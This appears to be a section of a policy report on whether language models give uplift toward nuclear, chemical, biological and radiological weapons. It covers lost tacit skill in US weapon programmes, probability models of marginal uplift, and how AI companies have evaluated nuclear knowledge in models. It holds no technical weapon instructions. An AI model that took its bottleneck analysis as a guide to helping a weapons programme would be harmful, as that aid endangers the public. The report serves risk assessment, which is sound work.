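American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi, in the interviews described earlier, that a test can show that something went wrong without showing what. A nuclear explosion is so fast and destructive that instruments record mostly its overall result. Several calculations may fit that result, and one that fits may be completely wrong in other circumstances. The designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it, and sometimes they did not know why a program had predicted the yield correctly.

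Established nuclear powers ran many tests. Buffett reports that the United States averaged six tests per new model, while France said it needed up to 22 for one. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were experiments to improve the designers' understanding, not trials of a particular weapon. A new nuclear state that carries out one successful test has good evidence that its device can work, but much weaker evidence that a lighter version for a missile would work.

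The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes what US laboratories use instead, including underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion and supercomputer simulations of one. Senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos told the article's author that the arsenal's reliability still ultimately depends on their scientists' judgement.

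### How few people have the judgement

Few people have that judgement, and designers estimate that a newcomer needs perhaps ten years to acquire it. One designer estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. Dennis also gives a figure of about fifty.

These figures are recollections of people inside the laboratories, and there was no agreed test of who counted as fully experienced. Buffett repeats the training figures from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so her paper does not confirm them independently. Whether the number was fifty or seventy, the country with the most money and the most tests had fewer experienced designers than a large school has teachers.

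Training took so long partly because young designers learned from nuclear tests, which were scarce. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule. After testing ended, training became longer and more formal, according to Gusterson (2005). New designers had to learn from old test records and simulations what their seniors had learned from seeing their own predictions fail in tests.

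A language model could shorten the physics and mathematics part of this training, but it could help less with the part that depends on secret test records.

### Settling disputes between experts

Designers alone could not keep an arsenal working. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, describes weapon work as shared among several expert communities. Code developers write the programs that simulate an explosion. Engineers turn a design into parts and make the weapon fit its missile or aircraft. Surveillance staff check weapons from the arsenal for signs of ageing. These groups know different things and can disagree about whether a weapon is sound. Sims calls the skill of settling such technical disputes "transactional knowledge".

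Designers need this skill, for example, to judge whether a scratch on a part matters. Weapons have thousands of parts, and some get nicked or scratched during manufacture. Most of the damage is harmless, but some could affect how the weapon performs, and throwing away or fully testing every marked part would cost far too much. The production plants therefore sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which damage mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that in the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. The system depended on plant staff knowing what was worth reporting and on designers trusting descriptions of parts they might never see.

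NNSA's refurbishment of the B61 bomb, which it undertook to extend the life of a weapon with ageing parts, shows what can happen when people handle such disputes badly. In 2001 NNSA's laboratories and plants said they could not finish the first refurbished bomb before September 2008. NNSA set a date of June 2006, partly to avoid a conflict with another warhead programme. According to GAO, NNSA assumed that computer modelling would be enough to get a component's design right and that a physical test would then succeed.

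Some of the tests failed. The Air Force and reviewers from Livermore recommended more testing before production, but NNSA went ahead with production to stay on schedule and agreed to extra tests later. The Air Force officer who should have warned of problems early lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so. NNSA had also spent time and money trying to meet a requirement from the 1960s that the military no longer needed, because nobody had reviewed it in time.

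NNSA finished on schedule in November 2008, but it had refurbished less than a third of the planned number of bombs, at almost twice the planned cost per bomb, and the refurbished bombs did not meet all the objectives. GAO found that NNSA had not yet shown the bombs would do everything required of them, not that they would have failed in use. Without that evidence the bombs were less credible, even if every bomb was sound.

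The mistaken faith in modelling is a warning about AI. Someone who asks a language model about physics, engineering and inspection gets all the answers from the same source, so an error in one may reappear in the others. The Livermore reviewers and the Air Force, by contrast, had their own reasons to doubt NNSA's results.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to the common view, because the tacit knowledge behind them can die out. Short of a social catastrophe, the physics in textbooks will survive. But if design and production stopped for long enough, "say, two generations", the people who knew how to do the work would have died without teaching anyone. Their successors would have the old drawings and perhaps some old weapons, but would have to reinvent much of the skill.

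They compare this to archaeologists teaching themselves to make stone tools. The archaeologists can make good tools, but nobody can be sure that they use the same methods as their ancestors.

MacKenzie and Spinardi call this uninvention only in an "important (though qualified) sense". Later builders would know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it was to make, and they could draw on skills from civil nuclear power and other military work. Rearmament would therefore be slow and difficult, but not impossible. Ritchie argues that lasting disarmament also depends on changing what nuclear weapons mean to people and on new ways of governing, since a country that still wanted the weapons could rebuild the skill.

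Soon after the United States stopped nuclear testing, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that a country could quite plausibly lose much of its nuclear weapons skill by accident, and not only through deliberate disarmament.

Sims replies that tacit knowledge changed form when testing ended rather than simply vanishing, because weapon scientists needed different skills. Staff who once learned by predicting test results now have to judge whether a simulation is trustworthy, or how an ageing part affects the weapon around it. These judgements are also hard to write down, and staff learn them from colleagues. Weapon scientists still have to settle disputes among themselves, so they keep practising that skill even though they no longer test weapons.

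The American record since 1992 supports Sims on one point. The laboratories still vouch for the arsenal, and they have trained people who never took part in a nuclear test. But they might be wrong about some of their weapons, and nobody can be certain without a test. Experts can lose some of the skill that justified their confidence without losing the confidence itself or their government's trust. Buffett feared this was happening at Livermore. She argued that the laboratory's working environment and record-keeping did not do enough to pass on tacit knowledge, and that the civil nuclear power industry had taken the problem more seriously. She was an Air Force nurse with a public health degree, not a weapon scientist, and her paper is more useful for explaining the worry than as evidence for it.

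MacKenzie and Spinardi's own prediction cannot be judged yet. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, two generations without testing will not have passed until some time between 2042 and 2052, and the United States has never stopped weapon work altogether. Even if Sims is right about American laboratories, his account may not reveal much about a country that closed its laboratories and sent everyone home, because the skills he describes survive by changing as people go on working together.

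### Fogbank

The best-documented case of lost skill in the American programme concerns a material called Fogbank. Its composition and purpose are secret. NNSA needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles.

The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, but the plant closed in the 1990s and workers later dismantled all of it except a small pilot plant. In 2000, at the start of the W76 programme, NNSA identified making the material as one of its highest risks. GAO found that the agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left.

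By GAO's account, NNSA had few records, so it lacked explicit knowledge as well as experienced people. The account therefore doesn't support the claim, sometimes made about this episode, that full instructions turned out to be useless. Better notes might have saved NNSA a good deal of trouble, though nobody can tell how much would have remained.

NNSA had a sensible plan but carried out each part badly. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and develop a substitute material in case all this failed. The new plant, the site's first new manufacturing plant in thirty years, opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The construction schedule had been unrealistic, NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules, and the manager responsible for the warhead had no authority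 over the building work. NNSA also moved money away from the pilot plant after 2003 and did not develop the substitute until late.

The first refurbished W76 was due in September 2007 but arrived in September 2008. NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems, and the Navy had difficulty planning warhead replacements on its submarines.

In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe and said it had run into the problems expected when starting production of any complex material. It accepted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. But GAO was more specific about what was missing, and NNSA had an obvious interest in reassuring the public.

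A more important disagreement is whether lost skill or poor management caused the delay. A journalist took the GAO report as evidence of eroding expertise, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that it showed two terribly mismanaged programmes. GAO's findings partly support both views. NNSA needed two years for relearning because the skill had been lost, and poor management then used up one of those years. A well-run programme might have recovered the skill without delaying any warheads.

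NNSA did recover the ability to make Fogbank. It reported that it had been doing so successfully since spring 2008, with help from across the weapons complex and from private companies, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. In the argument over uninvention, this is evidence that a rich state can restore one lost skill within a few years while the rest of its programme keeps running. It would be rash to assume that a state could do the same after letting every such skill lapse at once.

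### Restarting plutonium pit production

The United States is trying to restore large-scale production of plutonium pits, the central cores of nuclear weapons, which it has not made regularly since 1989. To meet military and legal requirements, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) must be able to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030. It plans to make 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

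The United States has decades of secret records, plenty of plutonium and the laboratories that designed its existing weapons, but in 2022 officials told Congress that it would not be able to produce 80 plutonium pits a year by 2030. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) explains that the work is difficult and expensive because plutonium is dangerous and requires careful handling. GAO judged that restoring pit production was probably NNSA's largest investment in weapon manufacturing so far, and identified potential costs of at least $18 billion to $24 billion.

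Its main criticism was that NNSA did not know the full cost or have a complete schedule. GAO had recommended in 2020 that the agency create a single master schedule for its plutonium work, so that a delay in one place would show up in the plans for the others. NNSA had still not done so when GAO reported again in February 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). GAO also found that, of twelve other large NNSA building projects that did not yet have a firm cost and schedule, eight were on hold, being redesigned, having design problems or being assessed for the cost of such problems.

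As of April 2026, NNSA also had no estimate of the lifetime cost of pit production, and it expected to finish one in December. It had already passed major milestones without that estimate, including the first production pit. Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary* reports that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. The administration's goal is 100 pits during President Trump's term.

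Savannah River is further behind. On 15 October 2026 the Department of Energy approved the scope, cost and schedule of the main building there, and Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility* reports that full construction can now go ahead. The approved cost is $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That building alone is now expected to cost almost as much as the top of the range GAO gave three years earlier for potential costs at both sites, though GAO presented that range as a minimum.

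NNSA is building a separate centre at Savannah River, with no nuclear material in it, where future pit production staff can practise, so it clearly does not expect documents to be enough for them. Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility* describes a ceremony there in September 2026 for the first delivery of equipment. The centre is good evidence that pit production takes practised skill. But GAO's criticisms are mostly about construction, costs and planning, so a shortage of skill probably explains only a small part of the delay to date.

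Some critics think the programme should move more slowly. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that NNSA is cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist.

The United States went more than thirty years without regular pit production, and its adversaries still took its arsenal seriously because it already had thousands of weapons and the results of its past tests. A new nuclear state has neither, so it needs a working production line before it can have a credible arsenal.

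## Marginal uplift: definition, arithmetic and comparison across weapon types

How much an AI system helps depends on who is using it, what they are trying to do and what they could have done without it. A language model that could explain every stage of pit production would not speed up construction at Savannah River, but the same explanations might save months for a government that already had a plant and whose engineers were stuck on one problem.

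### Actor, outcome and baseline

Marginal uplift is the difference an AI system makes compared with the baseline, which is what the same actor could do without it. If the actor's chance of success is P0 at the baseline and P1 with the system, the absolute uplift is P1 − P0 and the relative uplift is P1 ÷ P0. A relative uplift of 1 means the system made no difference. It can fall below 1 if the system's bad advice leads the actor into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

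Uplift is different from the knowledge a model contains. A model might answer every question in a physics examination and still give no uplift to a physicist who already knows the answers, or to a novice who can't act on them. People in between may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts may use AI to move into a neighbouring field.

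Uplift is also different from total risk. A rich state determined to build a bomb might have a 60 per cent chance of success with or without a chatbot. The total risk would be high, but the uplift from the chatbot would be zero.

Uplift can depend as much on the outcome being measured as on the actor. An assistant that did the Livermore physicists' work in a week would have given them much uplift towards a design on paper, but very little towards a weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) likewise warns that uplift measurements depend on the task, the users, the model and the baseline, so a figure reported without them is hard to interpret.

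### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known version of this comparison in the AI debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked how much risk an open model adds compared with closed models, web search or other existing technology. An open model is one whose developers publish its weights, the numerical values produced by training, so that anyone can run and alter it. Some people feared that criminals and terrorists would use open models, while others thought the models merely repeated what was already on the internet.

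Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security. An analyst first describes the threat and who might carry it out, then estimates the risk and identifies the defences that would exist without open models. She then asks how much risk open models add, how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and how uncertain her answers are. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, though they added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

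The added risk varies by type of misuse. It was judged low for finding flaws in software, partly because attackers have had automated tools for that for years, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce. For biological weapons, the missing comparison caused confusion. One person could correctly point out that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another could correctly reply that the information is already online.

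The general idea is older than the AI debate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in nuclear energy and in European transport regulation, where one principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than existing ones. The paper also shows that AI companies have not settled on a baseline. A company can compare its model with human performance, the technology of some earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. By October 2025, at least six companies' safety policies referred in some way to competitors' models.

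The choice of baseline can greatly change the reported uplift. Suppose five models appear in succession, and each multiplies a group's chance of success by 1.2 relative to the previous model. Each developer could truthfully report a relative uplift of 1.2, but the group's chance would be about 2.5 times what it was before the first model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem and recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the danger to a frog not noticing that the water is heating up.

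The right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has helped is one without AI. A company deciding whether to release another model also has reason to measure what that model adds to those already available, but a small addition doesn't prove that the total uplift is small. Both comparisons are difficult, because the pre-AI baseline becomes harder to reconstruct as search engines build AI into their results, and companies often can't tell how capable or well protected a competitor's model is. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against any baseline.

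### Success as a product of probabilities

An actor that has to complete several steps succeeds only if it completes all of them. Its overall chance is therefore the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second given that it has completed the first, and so on:

P(success) = P(material) × P(design, given material) × P(engineering, given both) × P(completion undetected, given the rest)

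The table below applies this formula to a group that wants a nuclear weapon. The figures are invented to show how the arithmetic works. In both cases, an AI system raises the chance of getting a usable design from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else.

| Step | Scarce material, no AI | Scarce material, with AI | Easier material, no AI | Easier material, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
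| Design | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Engineering | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Completion undetected | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Success | 5 in a million | 9 in a million | 2,500 in a million | 4,500 in a million |

The relative uplift is 1.8 in both cases, because 0.9 is 1.8 times 0.5 and the other steps cancel out. The absolute uplift from the same design help is 4 in a million when material is scarce and 2,000 in a million, or 500 times as much, when the group has an even chance of getting material.

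A bottleneck at one step therefore limits the absolute uplift from help with other steps, but not the relative uplift. Even a perfect design assistant, which raised the chance of success at the design step from 0.5 to 1, would raise the overall chance for the group with scarce material only from 5 to 10 in a million. Raising that group's chance of getting material from 0.001 to 0.002 would have the same effect. A little help with the hardest step can therefore matter more than a lot of help with an easier one.

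Both "AI nearly doubles the chance of a nuclear attack" and "AI adds four chances in a million" accurately describe the first case. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. This is good advice for judging how much an increase matters.

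Relative uplift is easier to measure than absolute uplift. A researcher can test how much a model improves people's work on one step without knowing about the rest. To turn the result into an absolute figure, she needs a probability for every other step, and nobody has reliable ones for nuclear terrorism. Downes and Hobbs (2017) report in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that expert estimates of the annual chance of an attack run from one in three billion to more than one in two. If the lowest estimate is right, a relative uplift of 1.8 adds less than one chance in three billion per year.

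Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism are misleading, and that models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree. The formula works well for this, because anyone who thinks AI makes nuclear terrorism much more likely must believe that nuclear material is easier to get than most specialists think, that AI helps with getting it, or that AI changes how many groups try.

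### From probability to expected harm

A chance of success tells a government little unless it also knows how often people try and how much damage a success would do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put these together for each way of causing harm:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the result with AI minus the result without it. AI can raise any of the three terms. The total is also adjusted for how widely a company releases its model, since a model that anyone can download and alter is likely to add more harm than one open only to vetted customers.

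Small probabilities can still matter for nuclear weapons because of the last term. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, put the cost of one attack at $4 trillion. At that cost, the added probability of 4 in a million in the example raises the expected loss by $16 million per attempt, and the added 0.002 raises it by $8 billion. A government might reasonably spend something to prevent even the smaller loss, but it would get much better value from securing fissile material.

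Bunn's own illustration assumes a less severe bottleneck. He supposed that two groups were capable of nuclear terrorism and that each had a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or material in any year. Each attempt had about a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. If it succeeded, the group had a 40 per cent chance of then producing a working device and a 70 per cent chance of delivering it. Each attempt had a 5.6 per cent chance of ending in an attack, and the chance of at least one attack in ten years was 29 per cent.

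If an AI system raised Bunn's 40 per cent to 60 per cent and his other figures stayed the same, the ten-year chance of a nuclear terrorist attack would rise from 29 to about 41 per cent. This is a smaller relative increase than in the invented example, but a far larger absolute one, because Bunn gave his groups a one-in-five chance of getting material instead of one in a thousand. He offered his numbers as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. Twenty years without an attack make them look somewhat high, though a 29 per cent risk per decade would still give about an even chance of no attack in twenty years.

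*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts can first estimate the baseline from historical frequencies and case studies, then add the effect of AI. This is much easier for cyberattacks because they happen constantly. Anterola and colleagues tried the method on biological weapons but could not produce a defensible figure, because sophisticated modern attacks have been too rare to supply frequencies for any of the three terms. The problem is more extreme for nuclear terrorism, which has never succeeded.

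### Uplift in time

Uplift in speed is calculated differently because people can work on several steps at once. Suppose a secret programme spends eight years producing material, settles a design in four of those years, and then spends two years on assembly and preparation. It takes ten years in total, and would still take ten if AI halved the design time.

The critical path is the sequence of tasks that determines when a project finishes. In this example, producing the material is on the critical path and design is not. If AI cut two years from producing the material, the programme would finish two years sooner. If it cut the material work to three years, the four years of design would become the bottleneck, and help with design would then shorten the programme. A state that already had enough material would have design as its bottleneck from the start, and halving the design work would cut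 its time to a weapon from six years to four.

Finishing sooner also leaves a secret programme fewer years in which to be discovered or collapse. At the 20 per cent yearly risk used in the earlier example, finishing in eight years instead of ten would multiply its chance of completion by nearly 1.6. Saving two years on design would not improve that chance. The main exception is that designers who finish early may be able to help with the material, or may leave, so that fewer people could expose the programme.

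### Where the product model goes wrong

The formula is exact if each probability takes account of the steps before it. Analysts go wrong when they estimate each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps were independent. *The Atomic Terrorist* (Mueller, 2008) already assumes that the barriers are independent, and the same assumption weakens Mueller's later count of about twenty hurdles.

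Suppose half of all groups are well run and have a 90 per cent chance of success at each of three steps, while the other half are badly run and have a 10 per cent chance at each. The average chance at each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying three of these gives 12.5 per cent. But the well-run groups complete all three steps 73 per cent of the time and the badly run groups almost never do, so the overall chance of success is 36.5 per cent. Treating the steps as independent therefore makes the danger look about a third as large as it is.

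The same connection can make a model's help look larger than it is. Of 1,000 hypothetical groups that have material, 500 get a design without AI, and one in ten of those, or 50, also manage the engineering. With AI, another 400 groups get a design. But these groups could not have produced a design themselves, and perhaps only one in fifty can do the engineering, which adds 8 successes. The number of groups with a design rises by a factor of 1.8, but the number of successes rises only from 50 to 58, a relative uplift of 1.16.

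A system that helps a little with many steps may be more dangerous than one that helps a lot with a single step. In the invented nuclear example, a 30 per cent improvement in each of design, engineering and avoiding detection would multiply the chance of success by 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the excellent design assistant. In Bunn's example of reducing risk, if governments halved both the chance of getting material and the chance of turning it into a weapon, his estimate of the ten-year risk would fall from 29 to 8 per cent.

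A group that uses a model instead of hiring an expert may spend the savings on equipment, so the model's help with design also indirectly helps with engineering. Allison and Herzog think machine expertise may stand in for skilled staff in this way. For a group that could easily have hired the expert, the uplift is mostly lower cost and greater secrecy.

Some steps can be solved in several ways, and the actor needs only one to work. Three independent methods with a 10 per cent chance each give a 27 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Anterola and colleagues point out that an analyst who considers only one method will underestimate the actor's chance of success. A model that suggested a second method after the first had failed might provide uplift, even if it explained neither method better than a textbook.

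The product model is least informative about how many people try. Bunn expects most groups to act when they think their chances are good. Allison and Herzog argue that states once deterred by the complexity of a bomb may come to see building one as feasible. If AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.8 and tripled the number of attempts, expected harm would rise by a factor of 5.4. Even a useless language model could add attempts by making its users overconfident. Most of those attempts would fail, and some would alert the police, but a failed attempt can still hurt people. A language model that gave truthful answers could reduce the number of attempts if it convinced its users that the project was hopeless.

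### Chemical, biological and radiological weapons

These weapons do not require highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and their materials are generally easier to get. By the arithmetic, knowledge should therefore count for more in absolute terms, but only if it is hard to get without AI and no other step is a bottleneck.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo took an interest in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s, which allows a rough comparison of the three for a single actor. The sect had a great deal of money and members with scientific training. It never came close to building a nuclear weapon, and its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It did produce a nerve agent, which it released in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many more. One case can't establish a general ranking, but this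 one fits the view that chemical weapons were the easiest of the three for a group of this kind.

Many of the skills needed to make chemical weapons are ordinary chemistry, which thousands of people practise for a living. A model could help a group whose members lack that training. However, governments control some of the ingredients, and making a large quantity of poison without poisoning oneself, then spreading it, is still difficult practical work. A successful attack also usually does less harm than a nuclear weapon, because the poison does not multiply.

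The living organisms used in biological weapons can reproduce, unlike uranium, so an actor does not need an industry to turn a small quantity into a larger one. For the same reason, a contagious disease could keep causing harm far from the attack. A given absolute uplift could therefore matter much more for biological weapons than for chemical ones.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and judge that information is the main barrier only at the planning stage, though it plays some part in a later one. The main barriers at the other stages are physical access, laboratory skill, or institutions that screen orders and watch for outbreaks. While those barriers hold, even very large gains in planning may raise the overall chance of success only slightly. But the group calls this a "time-limited assumption", because specialised biological software and automated laboratories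 are weakening some of the barriers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI systems can combine scattered information and tailor it to a user's purpose, which lowers the expertise a newcomer needs. It also notes that some experts argue equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures would still be serious obstacles for novices.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The material is far more common than fissile material, since hospitals and industry use it, but this does not make a language model especially helpful. In 1987, people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart an abandoned medical radiation source without knowing what it was. Four people died, and the authorities checked more than 100,000 for contamination. Since people can cause that much harm by accident, a lack of information is probably not what stops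 someone who intends harm. A model might help plan a deliberate attack, but the likely harm is mostly contamination, fear and cleanup costs.

| Weapon type | Main obstacles | Likely value of advice from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material, then engineering and organisation | Small in absolute terms unless the actor has material or could make it |
| Chemical | Safe production in quantity, controlled ingredients, dispersal | Larger for groups without trained chemists |
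| Biological | Laboratory skill, access to the organism, dispersal | Disputed, but potentially large because the harm could be so great |
| Radiological | Access to a strong enough source, handling it | Probably small, because the actor needs little knowledge |

### The dispute over skill in biological weapons

How much AI adds to the biological danger depends largely on how much of the laboratory skill people can learn from text. The fullest case that this skill is a serious barrier is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which examined the American and Soviet programmes and smaller ones, including Aum Shinrikyo's. She argued that the scarce resource in making biological weapons is expertise rather than material. Living organisms behave unpredictably, and small differences in handling can ruin a batch, so a team needs people who have learned by practice what to look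 for.

She considered organisation as important as individual skill. Scientists have to share their failures and work together for years before a team becomes competent, and secrecy hinders this because leaders keep people apart to prevent leaks. This is close to Hymans's explanation of slow nuclear programmes. If she is right, a secret group would lose much of the benefit of recruiting good scientists, and a model that answered each member's questions separately might not restore it. But a model that every member could consult might replace some of the conversations that secrecy forbids.

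James Revill and Catherine Jefferson also took tacit knowledge seriously in a 2014 article on the biological weapons regime, but warned against treating it as a fixed barrier, because new tools can build a skill into equipment and better teaching can spread it. This fits Collins's distinction between knowledge that nobody has yet explained and knowledge that nobody can explain. Much of the skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found missing in past programmes may have been of the first kind, which a colleague could have put into words.

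More recent writers use her work but doubt that its conclusion will last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites her book on the barriers that used to limit who could do dangerous biological research, and argues that AI and other changes are steadily eroding them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still counts a lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill as a significant barrier for non-experts, but also reports an argument that these barriers are overstated.

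The historical evidence is an imperfect guide to future attempts. Well-funded programmes with trained staff struggled, which suggests that written instructions were not enough. But several of those programmes were meant to produce weapons that an army could store and rely on, whereas a terrorist group might settle for much less. Biological equipment and services have also improved since then. If a commercial kit now does what once took a skilled technician, that improvement belongs in the baseline and is not uplift from AI. It could still increase the absolute uplift from AI, because advice is more useful to someone who can carry it out.

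Evidence that a model can describe a procedure well doesn't settle the matter either. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, which appears in written plans, from what it calls real uplift, which appears in what people manage to do in a laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is about real uplift, so a higher score on a written test would barely weaken it. It would be seriously weakened if novices with a model could reliably do practical work that similar novices without one could not.

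### Is CBRN one category?

Policymakers and AI companies often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. A 2023 US executive order, for example, called for tests of whether AI could make all four easier to develop. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind has a single threshold for CBRN uplift, while the thresholds they compare from Anthropic and OpenAI cover only chemical and biological weapons.

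There are practical reasons for grouping the four weapon types. The same staff can write rules against helping with any of them. An actor who fails with one weapon may also turn to another, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Bunn notes that a group's interest in nuclear weapons depends partly on how hard they are to get compared with other weapons. A company that assessed only nuclear uplift could overlook a model that made a biological attack easier for people who still couldn't get nuclear weapons.

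The grouping works badly for measurement. A test of biological laboratory skill is almost no help in judging whether a group could get plutonium, and good answers about nuclear physics are no evidence that a novice could handle dangerous microbes. Averaging the two results would hide the one that matters. The same result, such as a relative uplift of 1.8 in planning, could mean a negligible change for one weapon and a serious one for another.

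Expected harm provides a common scale for comparing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons despite their differences. California's and New York's AI laws define catastrophic risk partly by outcome, as a material contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An analyst can apply the same threshold to all four weapon types, but must estimate attempts, success and harm separately for each. A company that declares its model safe for "CBRN" after testing only biological knowledge has not made those estimates for the other three.

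## How nuclear uplift from language models has been assessed

The most direct way to measure nuclear uplift would be a randomised experiment. Researchers would recruit many similar teams, give a random half access to an AI system, and set every team the same task. The success rate of the teams without AI would estimate the baseline chance of success, and the difference between the two groups' success rates would estimate the uplift.

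Nobody has published an experiment measuring how much language models help people build nuclear weapons. Testing the full task would mean having teams build weapons, which no government would permit and which would require fissile material for every team. Researchers can't measure the effect from real cases instead, because there are too few. If the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack were 1 per cent a year and AI doubled it to 2 per cent, the chance of twenty years without an attack would fall only from 82 to 67 per cent. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had raised the risk.

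### Why a smaller test is also hard

A government could set a smaller task, such as the paper design that Livermore asked of its three newcomers in the 1960s, and compare teams with and without a language model. Cleared weapon designers could mark the results, which would measure only help with design. Livermore ran a single team, which is too few to estimate a success rate. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 50 to 75 per cent would require about 58 teams in each group. At three person-years a team, the experiment would take nearly 350 person-years of physicists' time, and developers would have replaced the models long before it ended. It would also produce about seventy new bomb designs that the government would have to keep secret.

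A more basic problem is that AI companies are not allowed to know the answers. An employee without a security clearance can ask a model how part of a weapon works but can't tell whether the reply is right, and a weapon designer who can tell usually can't say so in public. According to the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 account of nuclear security, the lack of realistic information about threats makes it hard for companies to work out how a model could lead to harm, design tests for dangerous abilities, and decide what result should count as a serious risk.

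Apart from secrecy, the Forum points to the difficulty of deciding which knowledge to test for. In biology and chemistry, testers can identify knowledge that is dangerous in itself and check whether a model has it. In nuclear security, much of the danger comes from getting past the protection around a particular site, which a list of questions about nuclear physics would not test, and it is hard to say which facts would be harmful apart from that site.

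The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) ran the workshops on civil sites with the Forum and published its own report in December 2025. The report suggests that the AI community has discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones partly because progress seems to require nuclear expertise and access to secrets. It adds that few people are experts in both nuclear security and advanced AI.

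Both organisations concluded that AI is more likely to speed up familiar threats than to create new ones. They drew on the same discussions, which the Forum paid for, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some of the experts VCDNP consulted doubted how much the newest models add, since older software could already sift large amounts of data. Nobody at the workshops had measurements that could resolve this disagreement about the baseline.

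### Asking experts to judge a model's answers

Companies have mostly relied on subject experts to question a model and judge its answers. OpenAI did this for its 2023 report on GPT-4. The company described information as one "ingredient" of proliferation, alongside equipment and materials that are hard to obtain. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours.

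This early test did have a baseline, but it measured time spent looking things up. Saving several hours is trivial in a programme that takes years, unless the saving recurs at every step. The result is now mainly of historical interest because later models are far more capable.

In December 2024, OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its o1 model. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects questioned a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. This was sensible because refusals would have hidden what the model knew. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited the specialists, who had experience in industry and government. The company confined the work to unclassified information and said it could not reach a conclusive judgement about weapon development without the government's help.

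Experts may also misjudge how useful an answer would be to a beginner. They easily fill in its gaps and pass over its mistakes, so they may overrate it. Or they may underrate it, dismissing as elementary an explanation that would save a beginner a month. Researchers can find out which error is larger only by watching less expert people use the answers.

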